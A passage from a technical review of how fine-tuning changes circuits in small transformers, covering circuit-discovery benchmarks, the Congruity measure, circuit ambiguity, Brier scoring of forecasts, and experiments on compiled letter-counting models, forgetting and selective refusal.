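The middle column compares randomly chosen models, with ties counting as half. ACDC clearly beat plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing on components. Its advantage over subnetwork probing on connections was statistically significant but very small. The team could not distinguish ACDC from attribution patching with averaged gradients. On one model, which checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every tool except plain attribution patching did better than ACDC.

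Plain attribution patching did worse than all four alternatives. This casts doubt on the list of components that Chen and colleagues used to score their forecast in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, because the list came from attribution patching. The benchmark may exaggerate the method's weakness, because the method depends on gradients, which are unusually small in the SIIT models. ACDC generally found circuits more easily in Tracr models than in SIIT ones, so a tool that succeeds on a compiled model could still fail on one with more realistic weights.

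The area under the curve also summarises every possible threshold, but a researcher studying an unknown circuit has to choose one. Seth and colleagues limited each tool to a fixed number of components on GPT-2's indirect object task. ACDC's top choices included only 13% of the attention heads in the previously published circuit, compared with 60–67% for three attribution methods. They attribute ACDC's low result to the fixed budget, which suits ACDC badly, rather than to its search.

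Another tool, CD-T, found none of the published heads, but its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, where 1 is full recovery. The published circuit is an estimate too, so we can't tell from these results which tool is right.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a measure, Congruity, for testing whether two models run the same algorithm, with no need to describe the algorithm first.

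1. Make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit. The variant should run the same algorithm as the original.
2. Measure how closely a linear map can match each model's activations to those of its own variant and to those of the other model.
3. Score 1 for each model that is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat for $n$ rounds, add the scores to get $s$, and calculate $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

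If the algorithms differ, each model should always be closer to its own variant than to the other model, so $s = 2n$ and Congruity is 0. If the algorithms are the same, a model's own variant should be no closer than the other model, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way, $s$ is about $n$, and Congruity is near 1.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they trained 100 models with the *InterpBench* method, with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate.

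Congruity was high between models that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, which are related but different (one sorts in ascending order and another in descending order, for example), and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. If a fine-tuned model scored 0.43 against its pretrained version, that score alone would not be enough to decide whether to call the result reuse.

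They also applied the measure to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which earlier researchers had found to use different circuits for indirect object identification. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models unexpectedly resembled a GPT-2 model.

Using Congruity to check a fine-tuning forecast would raise two new problems. To make variants of the fine-tuned model, a researcher must already know which components lie outside its circuit, and that is part of what the test is meant to establish. Congruity could also be misleading when a mechanism is bypassed, because the mechanism still writes its variables into the stream and the activations might stay similar even though the output no longer depends on them. Sun and Toneva's calibration covers neither problem, because their programs all solve the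 same task and none of the 600 models was fine-tuned from one task to another.

### What does "known by construction" still mean?

Even a perfect search might report a change where none had happened, because many circuits can fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and tested every possible circuit in it.

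In the network, 85 circuits each gave all the right answers on their own. On average, each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. A search that started from two candidate algorithms found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every interchange intervention. If a tool picked one of the 85 circuits at random before fine-tuning and again afterwards, it would report a different circuit 84 times out of 85, even if no weight had changed.

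The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the ambiguity may be smaller in models with many tasks. These networks are tiny and not transformers. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

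This weakens the claim that a compiled circuit is "known" but doesn't refute it. The program and its compiled weights give a true description of the model, which accounts for every weight and predicts the result of any intervention. Other descriptions may also pass a limited test, such as reproducing the answers on a validation set. The claim is narrower for an SIIT model, because researchers know only how the output responds when they swap whole components on the inputs used in training.

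A forecast is therefore easier to check if it concerns the effect of a named variable rather than which circuit is the correct one. If a researcher specifies the slot, the inserted values and the test strings, they can test whether the output of the fine-tuned `frac_prevs` model still follows `is_x`, and the answer doesn't depend on the choice of circuit diagram.

### Fixing the labels beforehand

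If researchers see the results before deciding how to turn measurements into labels, they can get almost any label they like. One such decision is the tolerance, which is how far an answer can be from the true value and still count as correct. *InterpBench* averaged out everything except the known circuit of its `frac_prevs` model, and 28.9% of the answers counted as correct with a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 98.9% with a tolerance of 0.5. The 98.9% figure means very little, because a model that always answered 0.5 would be within 0.5 of every fraction between 0 and 1.

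The ablation method can matter just as much. Seth and colleagues tested one GPT-2 circuit by moving all other activations towards their values on a contrasting input, and the circuit scored 1.00. When they set the other components to zero instead, it scored 0.22. CD-T's circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the same two tests, so changing the test reverses the ranking.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) applies stricter rules to behaviour learned through an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model for fine-tuning. A candidate circuit passes only if switching it off removes the behaviour on every test prompt and the circuit alone produces the behaviour as well as the whole adapter does. If the intact model doesn't show the behaviour often enough, the procedure gives no verdict. If no candidate smaller than the full set passes, the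 procedure reports no circuit rather than relaxing the rule.

For the `frac_prevs` example, researchers might write down these rules before fine-tuning:

- Give no verdict unless the pretrained model responds to swaps as the program predicts on at least 95% of test pairs.
- Give no verdict unless the fine-tuned model answers at least 95% of new strings to within 0.05.
- Insert the pretrained values of `is_x` and average $r$ over the test pairs. Call the result reuse if the average is at least 0.8, replacement if it is at most 0.2, and mixed otherwise.

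Other thresholds could be reasonable. Researchers also need to decide beforehand how to score mixed results and runs without a verdict. These may well be the hardest cases to forecast, so dropping them afterwards would inflate the forecaster's score.

A researcher can test such rules by setting weights by hand to build the three mechanisms in the swap table, then checking that the rules label each one correctly. This partly makes up for not knowing what mechanism fine-tuning will produce, because the rules will have worked on known examples of both reuse and replacement.

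### Scoring the probability

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of reuse in run $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the run showed reuse and 0 if it showed replacement. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. If the true chance of reuse is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. This is lowest when $p = q$, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

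Suppose 80% of runs show reuse. Someone who knows nothing about the individual models can say 0.8 every time and score

$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16.$$

A forecast based on the models' mechanisms has to beat 0.16 to be worth anything.

| Forecast of reuse | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.99 | 0.196 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 for runs that show reuse, 0.4 for the rest | 0.04 |

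The forecaster who always says 0.99 and the one who always says 0.8 both favour the right outcome in 80% of runs, so reporting only the share of correct calls would not show that the first scores worse. Nobody knows in advance that the rate will be 80%, so a fairer baseline uses the rate from earlier runs. If that rate was 60%, always saying 0.6 would score 0.20.

Labeling errors limit how well any forecaster can score. If the measurement gives the wrong label in 10% of runs, whatever the true outcome, a forecaster who always knows the truth and is always certain scores 0.10 instead of 0. The apparent rate of reuse falls from 80% to 74%, and the best constant forecast then scores 0.19. The gap between these two forecasts shrinks from 0.16 to 0.09.

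The forecast in *Beyond Static Interpretability* can't be given a Brier score because it ranks components without giving labels or probabilities. The overlap between its top 50 and the measured top 50 also needs a baseline. Chen and colleagues ranked more than 2,000 components, so two random lists of 50 would share at most about 2.5% of their members on average. The forecast beat both this baseline and a more demanding one, the list made before fine-tuning.

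Overlap also counts all 50 places equally. In an analysis of their estimates, the top ten components accounted for nearly 90% of the total effect. A forecast could miss all ten and still equal their best overlap, 36%. Their comparison of whole circuits is somewhat more reassuring, because on all four tasks the forecast circuit diverged less from the fully fine-tuned model than the circuit found before fine-tuning did.

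### Which runs count as separate tests?

Running one program with a hundred random seeds does not give a hundred tests of a forecasting method. The seeds share the program, the task and usually the fine-tuning data, so their outcomes tend to agree. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent runs:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number of seeds per program, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same program. Ten programs with 100 seeds each make 1,000 runs. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 20 independent ones. If every seed of a program gives the same result, they are worth ten.

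Extra seeds help check a stated probability for one program, but even a perfect match would not show that the method works on other programs.

Different programs may not be independent either, as the duplicate circuits in *InterpBench* show. If a forecaster develops a method on models that double, square and halve numbers, a model that triples them is hardly a new test. Researchers should therefore hold out whole families of tasks, for example by developing a method on counting and elementwise programs and scoring it only on sorting programs.

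The same precaution applies to any part of a method that learns from past outcomes. For instance, Chen and colleagues trained a small predictor to choose how far to extrapolate, using the overlap with fully fine-tuned models as its target. A fair test of such a predictor uses tasks whose outcomes were not in its training data.

The runs must also include both outcomes. If every run ends in reuse, a forecaster who always gives reuse a probability of 1 gets a perfect score of 0 without any insight into mechanisms. Unmodified compiled models may end in reuse nearly every time, because gradients hardly reach the spare parts from which training would build a replacement. Researchers can make replacement more likely by adding noise to the idle weights, supplying spare attention heads or choosing fine-tuning data that a shortcut also fits. They can use pilot runs to find settings that produce both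 outcomes, and leave those runs out of the score.

Ideally, each family of tasks should include some models that show reuse and some that show replacement. If all the counting models showed reuse and all the sorting models showed replacement, a forecaster could score perfectly by recognising the task, without knowing anything about the model's circuit.

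## What happened when models with a known counting ability were fine-tuned?

When Lindner and colleagues released Tracr in 2023, they suggested using compiled models to study how learning affects circuits. Jain and colleagues did this later that year by fine-tuning a compiled model that counts the letter *a*. They then ran similar experiments on small transformers that had learned to count from data. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a pretrained ability and usually adds a small wrapper to it. Their results support this conclusion under some conditions but not others.

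### What it means to have an ability

Jain and colleagues divide each input $x$ into an identifier $x_i$, which determines the task, and the data $x_d$ to work on. In "count the *a*'s in *cbabacb*", the string is the data and the rest is the identifier. Let $f_C$ be the function that gives the right answer for task $C$. A model $M$ possesses the capability $C$ if, for every input with that identifier, there is some layer $l$ at which a linear readout gives the right answer:

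$$\text{Readout}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).$$

The definition covers only a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers. It also doesn't require the model to output the answer, so a fine-tuned model that still counts *a*'s in its middle layers but doesn't use the count has kept the capability. When Jain and colleagues report that a capability survived, they may therefore mean only that the model still has it, not that the model uses it.

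A capability is strongly relevant to the new task if applying some function $g$ to its output gives the right answer on every input, and weakly relevant if this works only on the fine-tuning examples. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper when the capability is weakly relevant and they can find specific components that compute $g$, usually in the second half of the network. They say the capability has been "revived" if removing those components, or training the model to forget them, brings back the old answers.

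The earlier letter-counting example, in which a model that can count *a*'s learns to count *b*'s, comes from the Counter task. Jain and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning strings in which *b*'s outnumbered *a*'s by a fixed amount, such as one. They tested each model separately on strings with and without this pattern. Adding one to the *a*-count gives the right answer, 3, for *cbabacb*, which fits the pattern, but gives 4 for *aacab*, which has only one *b*.

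### The compiled counter

The compiled model has three blocks, each with one attention head and an MLP. An early layer marks each *a*, and a head then attends to the marked letters so that later parts can compute the count. The input doesn't specify which letter to count, and the model can give only one answer per string, so it must stop reporting *a*'s to learn to report *b*'s. The loss of its old answers is therefore not evidence about what happened to the old circuit.

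Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps at four learning rates. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model counted *b*'s correctly, first on patterned strings and then on unpatterned ones.

| Learning rate | No patterned strings in training | Half patterned | All patterned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 96.3% / 98.8% | 99.4% / 95.9% | 98.3% / 0.2% |
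| 0.001 | 1.2% / 27.2% | 90.9% / 2.3% | 94.3% / 2.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0% / 28.7% | 65.1% / 5.6% | 98.3% / 0.2% |

When every training string fitted the pattern, the model learned a shortcut at every learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, it avoided the shortcut when a fifth of the training strings broke the pattern, and was right on 97.0% of unpatterned strings. When only a tenth broke the pattern, it was right on 39.3%. At 0.001, the model learned the shortcut even when half of the training strings broke the pattern. Such small steps apparently couldn't build a counter for *b*, although they could change the answers of the counter for *a*.

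The attention maps are mostly consistent with this. At 0.001, the head kept attending to *a*'s regardless of the data. At 0.01 with no patterned strings, it attended to both *a*'s and *b*'s. Attention to *b*'s fell as the share of patterned strings rose, and almost disappeared when every string fitted the pattern. At 0.1 without the pattern, training distorted the compiled circuit, and the model learned to count *b*'s in some other way.

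Saturated attention may explain part of this. The scores of letters that a compiled head ignores receive almost no gradient, so the head would tend to keep attending to *a*'s even if trained networks behaved quite differently. This could account for the attention maps at a learning rate of 0.001, but not fully for those at 0.01. At that rate, the same compiled model did come to attend to *b*'s when the pattern was absent, so the pattern in the data must have made a difference too.

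Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the wrapper. In a model fine-tuned on patterned strings, setting a single weight to zero raised accuracy at counting *a*'s by more than 60 percentage points. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so the gain did not come from repeating one common number. The effect appeared only in models trained on patterned strings.

They then retrained the fine-tuned models to count *a*'s. A model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01 recovered the ability even when retrained at a rate of 0.0001, and did so faster than a comparison model that had to learn it. A model fine-tuned at 0.1 did not recover the ability.

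A second compiled program gave less support to the general conclusion. It finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, counting letters earlier in the alphabet as larger. One block sorts the letters and a later block reads off the fifth. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model to return a letter of a different rank, which would require changing only the later block.

At the smallest learning rate, 0.0001, training left the sorting step intact, and the model was right on 88.6% of unpatterned strings even though every training string had fitted a shortcut. At the three larger rates, training distorted the sorting step. Jain and colleagues connect this distortion with poor performance on the new task, but a model trained at 0.1 on data without patterned strings was right on 99.3% of unpatterned strings. Training seems to have produced a working replacement for a circuit that the model could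 have reused.

### The learned counter

For their main experiments, Jain and colleagues trained transformers with about three million weights on strings from a probabilistic grammar. Each input began with tokens specifying a task, a letter and a number of positions, for example "count the *a*'s in the last 40 positions". The models learned five kinds of task, some involving counting and others finding positions. Unlike the compiled model, these models could in principle learn to count *b*'s and still count *a*'s when asked.

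The researchers varied how often each letter came up in pretraining. In the rare condition, 0.1% of the questions were about *b* and nearly all the rest were about *a*. The other two conditions raised the share of *b* questions to 10% and 30%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about *b*, mainly at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. The next table gives accuracy at counting *b*'s in unpatterned strings, before fine-tuning (second column) and after 10,000 steps at the higher learning rate.

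| Pretraining questions about *b* | Before | No patterned strings | 80% patterned | All patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 19.6% |

Jain and colleagues infer that a model with a relevant ability is likely to use it and avoid the shortcut. Their inference fits the columns where at least some strings break the pattern, but those are easy cases for the models in the lower two rows, because both could already count *b*'s almost perfectly.

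More surprisingly, the models in the last column lost most of their accuracy on unpatterned strings, even though they started with a nearly perfect counter for *b* and every training answer agreed with that counter. Their strong existing ability slowed the move to a shortcut but didn't prevent it. After 1,000 steps, the model in the 30% condition was still right 90.1% of the time. At the lower learning rate, it was still right 73.9% of the time after 10,000 steps.

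Frequency in the pretraining data also matters only through what the model has learned from it. When pretrained for 50,000 steps instead of 200,000, the model in the 10% condition counted *b*'s correctly only 15.8% of the time, and after fine-tuning it behaved much like the model in the rare condition. Forecasters should therefore test the pretrained model on the new task rather than rely on the composition of its training data.

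Accuracy on the old task changed in a similar way. When no training strings fitted the pattern, the 30% model still counted *a*'s correctly 97.5% of the time after fine-tuning at the higher rate, compared with only 10.2% for the rare model. When all the strings fitted the pattern, the models' accuracies were 41.2% and 17.5%. Jain and colleagues also mixed pretraining data into the fine-tuning set, at shares of 50%, 10% and 0.1%. The models learned the new task about equally well with each mixture, but those pretrained in the rare condition lost more of the old ability when the share was small.

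### Is the old ability still there?

The models that had rarely seen questions about *b* gave the clearest evidence of wrappers. Jain and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient on the old task and used the products to choose neurons whose removal should most improve the counting of *a*'s. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old answers and lowered accuracy on the new task. Because the neurons were chosen to produce this recovery, a useful control would be to apply the same procedure to a model that had never learned to count *a*'s. If that also produced a working counter, the recovery would not show that fine-tuning had left the original counter intact.

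Linear probes found the *a*-count in most fine-tuned models, and their accuracy varied from block to block much as it had before fine-tuning. In models that had rarely seen *b*, accuracy was noticeably lower at the higher learning rate and lower still at a third, even higher rate. For a given model, probes read the *a*-count more accurately when more of the fine-tuning strings fitted the pattern. This makes sense if training on patterned data leads the model to build on the *a*-count, while training on unpatterned data does nothing to preserve it.

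Another experiment revived the old ability without changing any weights. Jain and colleagues pretrained models with three different tokens that all meant "count". One appeared with questions about every letter, while the other two appeared only with questions about *a*. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about *b*, using the first token. Afterwards the models failed to count *a*'s when the request used that token, but if *b* had been common enough in pretraining, they counted them perfectly with either of the other two. Jain and colleagues compare this to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it not to do. A complete *a*-counter almost certainly survived in these models, since it could still produce the output.

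Training the models on the old task again (reverse fine-tuning) gave more mixed evidence. The comparison model had learned to count *b*'s in pretraining and then had to learn to count *a*'s.

| Model retrained to count *a*'s | Steps to high accuracy |
|---|---|
| *b* common in pretraining | 100 to 1,000 |
| *b* rare in pretraining | About 3,000 |
| Comparison model | 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

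Where *b* was common, the fine-tuned models relearned the old ability much faster than the comparison model learned it, but a wrapper was least necessary in those models. Where *b* was rare and the wrapper explanation matters most, relearning took two thirds as long as the comparison model took to learn the ability. The contrast was sharper at the lower learning rate, where the fine-tuned models recovered the ability but the comparison model did not learn it.

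Jain and colleagues then tried to remove the ability by training models to give the number of *b*'s when asked for the number of *a*'s. These models relearned the old task about as quickly as the other models did, and probes could still detect the number of *a*'s.

### Stories without twists

The last set of experiments used language models with 91 million weights, trained on TinyStories. Each story came with instructions that listed features such as a twist or a bad ending. Jain and colleagues tried to stop the models from writing twists in three ways. The first filtered out every story with a twist. The second also attached the twist instruction to stories without twists, and the third relabelled stories that had foreshadowing as having twists. They then retrained the models on stories with twists. The control was a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining.

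The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist, according to a GPT-3.5 classifier with 92% accuracy. Where there are two figures, the first is for the higher fine-tuning rate.

| Fine-tuning method | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% / 69% | 81% / 88% | 81% / 75% | 82% / 94% |
| Filtering, misleading instructions | 12% / 12% | 56% / 44% | 69% / 81% | 75% / 81% |
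| Filtering, relabelled foreshadowing | 31% / 50% | 88% / 81% | 50% / 62% | 75% / 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left many twists, so those models had little to relearn. The fairest comparison is between the models with misleading instructions and the control, because all of them started at 12%. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models reached 56% and 44%, while the control reached 31%.

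These figures are noisy, however. In one model the share went from 88% down to 50% and back up to 75%. All but one of the percentages in the table are multiples of one sixteenth, after rounding, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. If so, 56% and 31% would be nine stories and five. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, and the control's loss never fell as low.

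Probes could also still detect whether a story contained a twist, and their accuracy dropped only slightly at the lower learning rate. But recognising a twist is easier than writing one, so this is weaker evidence than the loss.

### Forecasts the results would support

Jain and colleagues did not publish forecasts before these experiments. They started from three hypotheses and chose settings that varied how relevant the pretrained ability was to the fine-tuning task, but drew their conclusions after seeing the outcomes. Their results can still be turned into forecasts for someone else to test.

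| Before fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The model already does the new task well, and some examples rule out the shortcut | Reuse of that ability, with the old task largely intact at small learning rates |
| The model does the new task badly, and a shortcut through an old ability fits every example | A wrapper on the old ability |
| The model does the new task badly, no shortcut fits, and the learning rate is moderate | A new mechanism for the task, with the old answers lost |
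| The model does the new task badly, no shortcut fits, and the learning rate is very small | Little learning of any kind |

The forecasts don't settle what happens when a model does the new task well but a shortcut also fits every example, as may happen in cases like the last column of the *b*-counting table. The outcome then depends on how long training continues. The boundary between "moderate" and "very small" learning rates also differs between tasks. A rate of 0.001 was too small for the compiled counter to learn about *b*'s but large enough to damage the compiled sorter, so applying the counter's boundary to the sorter would have led to a wrong forecast.

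### Persistence or use?

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that each of their tools has pitfalls, and argue that consistent results from several tools make their claims more robust. Agreement between tools is a good safeguard against any one being unreliable. It is less convincing as a way to tell a wrapper from a bypass, because probing, pruning and reverse fine-tuning all detect an old ability that the model could recover. All three would detect a bypassed counter, so their agreement doesn't show that the fine-tuned model was still using the counter.

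Failure on unpatterned strings is also inconclusive, since it shows only that the model learned some shortcut, not which one. The grammar's strings appear to contain just *a*, *b* and *c*. If the counts cover 40 positions and there is always one more *b* than *a*, the number of *b*'s is also $(41 - c)/2$, where $c$ is the number of *c*'s. A model could therefore count *c*'s instead of *a*'s. That seems unlikely for models that had hardly ever counted anything but *a*'s, but one could check by comparing their wrong answers with the number of *a*'s plus one. The tables report how often a model gave the *a*-count or the *b*-count, but not how often it gave the *a*-count plus one.

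There is better evidence that the compiled model used its *a*-count. After fine-tuning at 0.01 on patterned strings, it was right on 98.3% of new patterned strings while its counting head gave almost no attention to *b*'s. Only attention can bring information about other letters to the position where the model forms its count, so the answers very probably came from the *a*'s. The researchers did not test this directly with an interchange intervention on the *a*-count, although they knew where to intervene in the compiled model.

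The range of conditions is also narrow. The tasks consist of counting, finding positions, ranking letters and writing twists, and Jain and colleagues define fine-tuning to exclude large learning rates. When they tried larger ones, attention moved to the new letter, the sorting step broke and they could not revive one old ability. Their conclusion that replacement happens "rarely" therefore applies to the settings they chose and doesn't establish how often it happens in general.

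### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the compiled Counter experiment. The closest later test is in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped generating strings that used the omitted rules. But they could still use text containing those rules to predict what came next for far longer, often by orders of magnitude. This shows more than a probe would, because the old knowledge was still contributing to the output.

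Eventually that knowledge disappeared too. Luo and colleagues attribute this to random variation between training batches. If the gradient pushes the weights steadily in one direction, they move a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to $1/\eta$. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, so the distance grows as $\eta\sqrt{t}$ and the number of steps needed is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing the old behaviour should therefore take ten times as many steps, and losing the underlying knowledge a hundred times as many. Experiments at three learning rates fitted both predictions.

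On this account, small learning rates and short runs would make what persists look more permanent than it is. Jain and colleagues mostly used small rates and stopped after 10,000 steps, so they may have seen only the early phase. Luo and colleagues also found that, before the slow loss set in, models relearned rules above the lowest level much faster than untrained models learned them. After that, only the top-level rules were still quicker to relearn. They tested relearning with a single random seed.

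The same experiment shows a weakness of reverse fine-tuning as a measurement. Continued training made the old outputs less and less likely, so relearning began to take longer even though probes could still read the old knowledge almost perfectly. Slow relearning can therefore mean that knowledge is strongly suppressed rather than lost. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a compatible result in small networks with readable weights. After the researchers erased one logical rule, fine-tuning on unrelated rules could bring it back, and the weights moved almost exactly opposite to the change that had erased it.

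The new data can also determine whether the loss is temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught transformers two sets of facts about invented people, then trained them only on new people. When the new facts overlapped with only one old set, recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though its facts never reappeared, and then slowly declined. When the new facts overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start.

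Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to all the model's internal states shifting in the same direction, which hides old facts without erasing them. Normalisation reverses the shift once the model has learned the new facts. In their simplified model, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent. Tracr's models have no normalisation, so a compiled testbed might miss this kind of recovery.

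Other studies confirm that old abilities often come back quickly. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), pretrained robot-control models regained their best performance on old tasks in under 10% of the original training steps. Models without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as the first time. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) first matched a once-capable model's behaviour to that of a model that had never had the ability. The once-capable model still learned it faster, which rules out the different starting points that complicate the TinyStories results. *Lost but not erased* (2026) looked for the source of such an advantage by exchanging layers between speech models that had forgotten a language and comparison models. The earliest layers, which process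 sound before it is sorted into phonemes, mattered most.

Studies that estimate circuits in language models more often report new structure. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared the top 5% of connections before and after fine-tuning. It found many additions and deletions, mostly in the middle layers, and describes the result as "a new circuit". *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning disrupted a Qwen model's circuits more than reinforcement learning did, though the model also learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that the original circuit for tracking objects was present in all three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, but two of them needed further components to reach their full performance.

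Some of this disagreement is about what to call an addition. *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, cites Jain and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning creates additional circuits. Jain and colleagues, however, stress how little fine-tuning changes. Both descriptions fit a wrapper, meaning new components that depend on an old circuit for their input.

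## Which properties of a pretrained model foretold what fine-tuning did?

Jain and colleagues varied how often a letter appeared in pretraining, which affected fine-tuning only through what the model had learned about that letter. Two 2026 studies measured what models had learned directly. One tested whether two tasks shared a circuit, and the other compared how models trained on different tasks represented the same cities. Both related something measurable before fine-tuning to what happened afterwards, though neither published forecasts.

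### Two copying tasks

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues trained small transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. The model has to infer the task only from four worked examples, such as *kqzbn* followed by *k*, and apply the same rule to a fifth string.

Models in the *balanced* group saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining. In the *imbalanced* group, 90% of the early sequences used copy-last, and that share fell gradually to 50%. All 100 imbalanced models learned both tasks, reaching at least 90% accuracy on new sequences, but only 22 of 100 balanced models did. The other 78 memorised the training sequences, and on new ones they copied one end or the other at random. (An appendix gives 30 models per group instead of 100.) Memorisation doesn't fully explain the difference between the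 groups, because when every pass used fresh sequences, 19 of 20 imbalanced models learned both tasks and none of 20 balanced models did.

Each model has two layers, each with attention followed by an MLP. The researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average to find out which parts the tasks depended on. They tested only models that had learned both tasks.

| Pretraining | Copy-first accuracy | Copy-last accuracy |
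|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |

In the balanced models, both tasks depend on this attention layer. Without it, accuracy is close to that of picking an end at random. In the imbalanced models, only copy-first depends on it. Bruijns and colleagues conclude that imbalanced pretraining gives the tasks separate, though partly overlapping, circuits.

The imbalanced models' scores also fit a slightly different explanation. These models may copy the last symbol by default, as they learned to do early on, and use the second attention layer to override that default when the examples call for copy-first. The symbols come from an alphabet of 50, so the first and last match in about 2% of strings. A model that always copied the last symbol would therefore score about 2% on copy-first and 100% on copy-last, almost exactly what these models scored.

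In a second experiment, the researchers traced how information about the task reaches the answer. They ran a model on four examples of one task, then changed the examples' labels to fit the other task and ran it again. In the second run, they restored one internal signal from the first run and measured how much of the original accuracy came back. The signals included the attention heads' *keys*, which determine where a head reads from, and their *values*, which determine what it copies.

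| Signal restored | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in the second attention layer | 99.8% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Values in the second attention layer | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| Input to the second MLP | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 89.3% |

The balanced models use one route for both tasks. On average, the imbalanced models use mainly the keys for copy-first and mainly the MLP for copy-last, but individual models differ a great deal, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points. Restoring the keys and values together also recovers copy-last completely, even though averaging out the same attention layer hardly harmed it, so the layer can evidently support copy-last without being needed for it.

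### Refusing one task and keeping the other

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to answer one task with a special refusal token while still performing the other. Nine tenths of the fine-tuning sequences used the refused task, and the rest used the other task with its normal answers. The learning rate was a thirtieth of the pretraining rate.

Both groups learned to refuse. The imbalanced models rarely refused the kept task at any point. The balanced models often refused it early in fine-tuning, and their accuracy on it fell before recovering as training continued. A researcher who tested only the finished models could have missed most of this spillover.

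The models' internal vectors suggest why it happened. Just before fine-tuning, the researchers compared the final residual stream on pairs of inputs that differed only in which task the examples showed. In the balanced models, the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. In the imbalanced models, the similarity was close to 0. Consider just the output weights for the refusal token. Training on one refused example moves these weights in the direction of that example's final vector, $h_r$. If $h_k$ is the final vector for a kept example, its refusal score changes in proportion to

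$$h_r \cdot h_k = \lVert h_r\rVert\,\lVert h_k\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. When the cosine is close to 1, teaching the model to refuse one task raises the refusal score for the other by about as much. When it is close to 0, the other score barely moves. Fine-tuning also changes other weights, so this is only part of the explanation. The one tenth of kept examples pushes in the opposite direction, which may be why the balanced models recovered, and their two vectors did move apart during fine-tuning.

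The researchers used patching to locate the new refusal behaviour in the fine-tuned models. They took a signal from the model's run on an input it should refuse and inserted it into the run on the matching input for the kept task. In the balanced models, inserting the second attention layer's keys caused refusals, while the second MLP contributed nothing. In the imbalanced models, the keys, the values and the MLP all contributed. In both groups, refusal depended on the components that had mattered most before fine-tuning.

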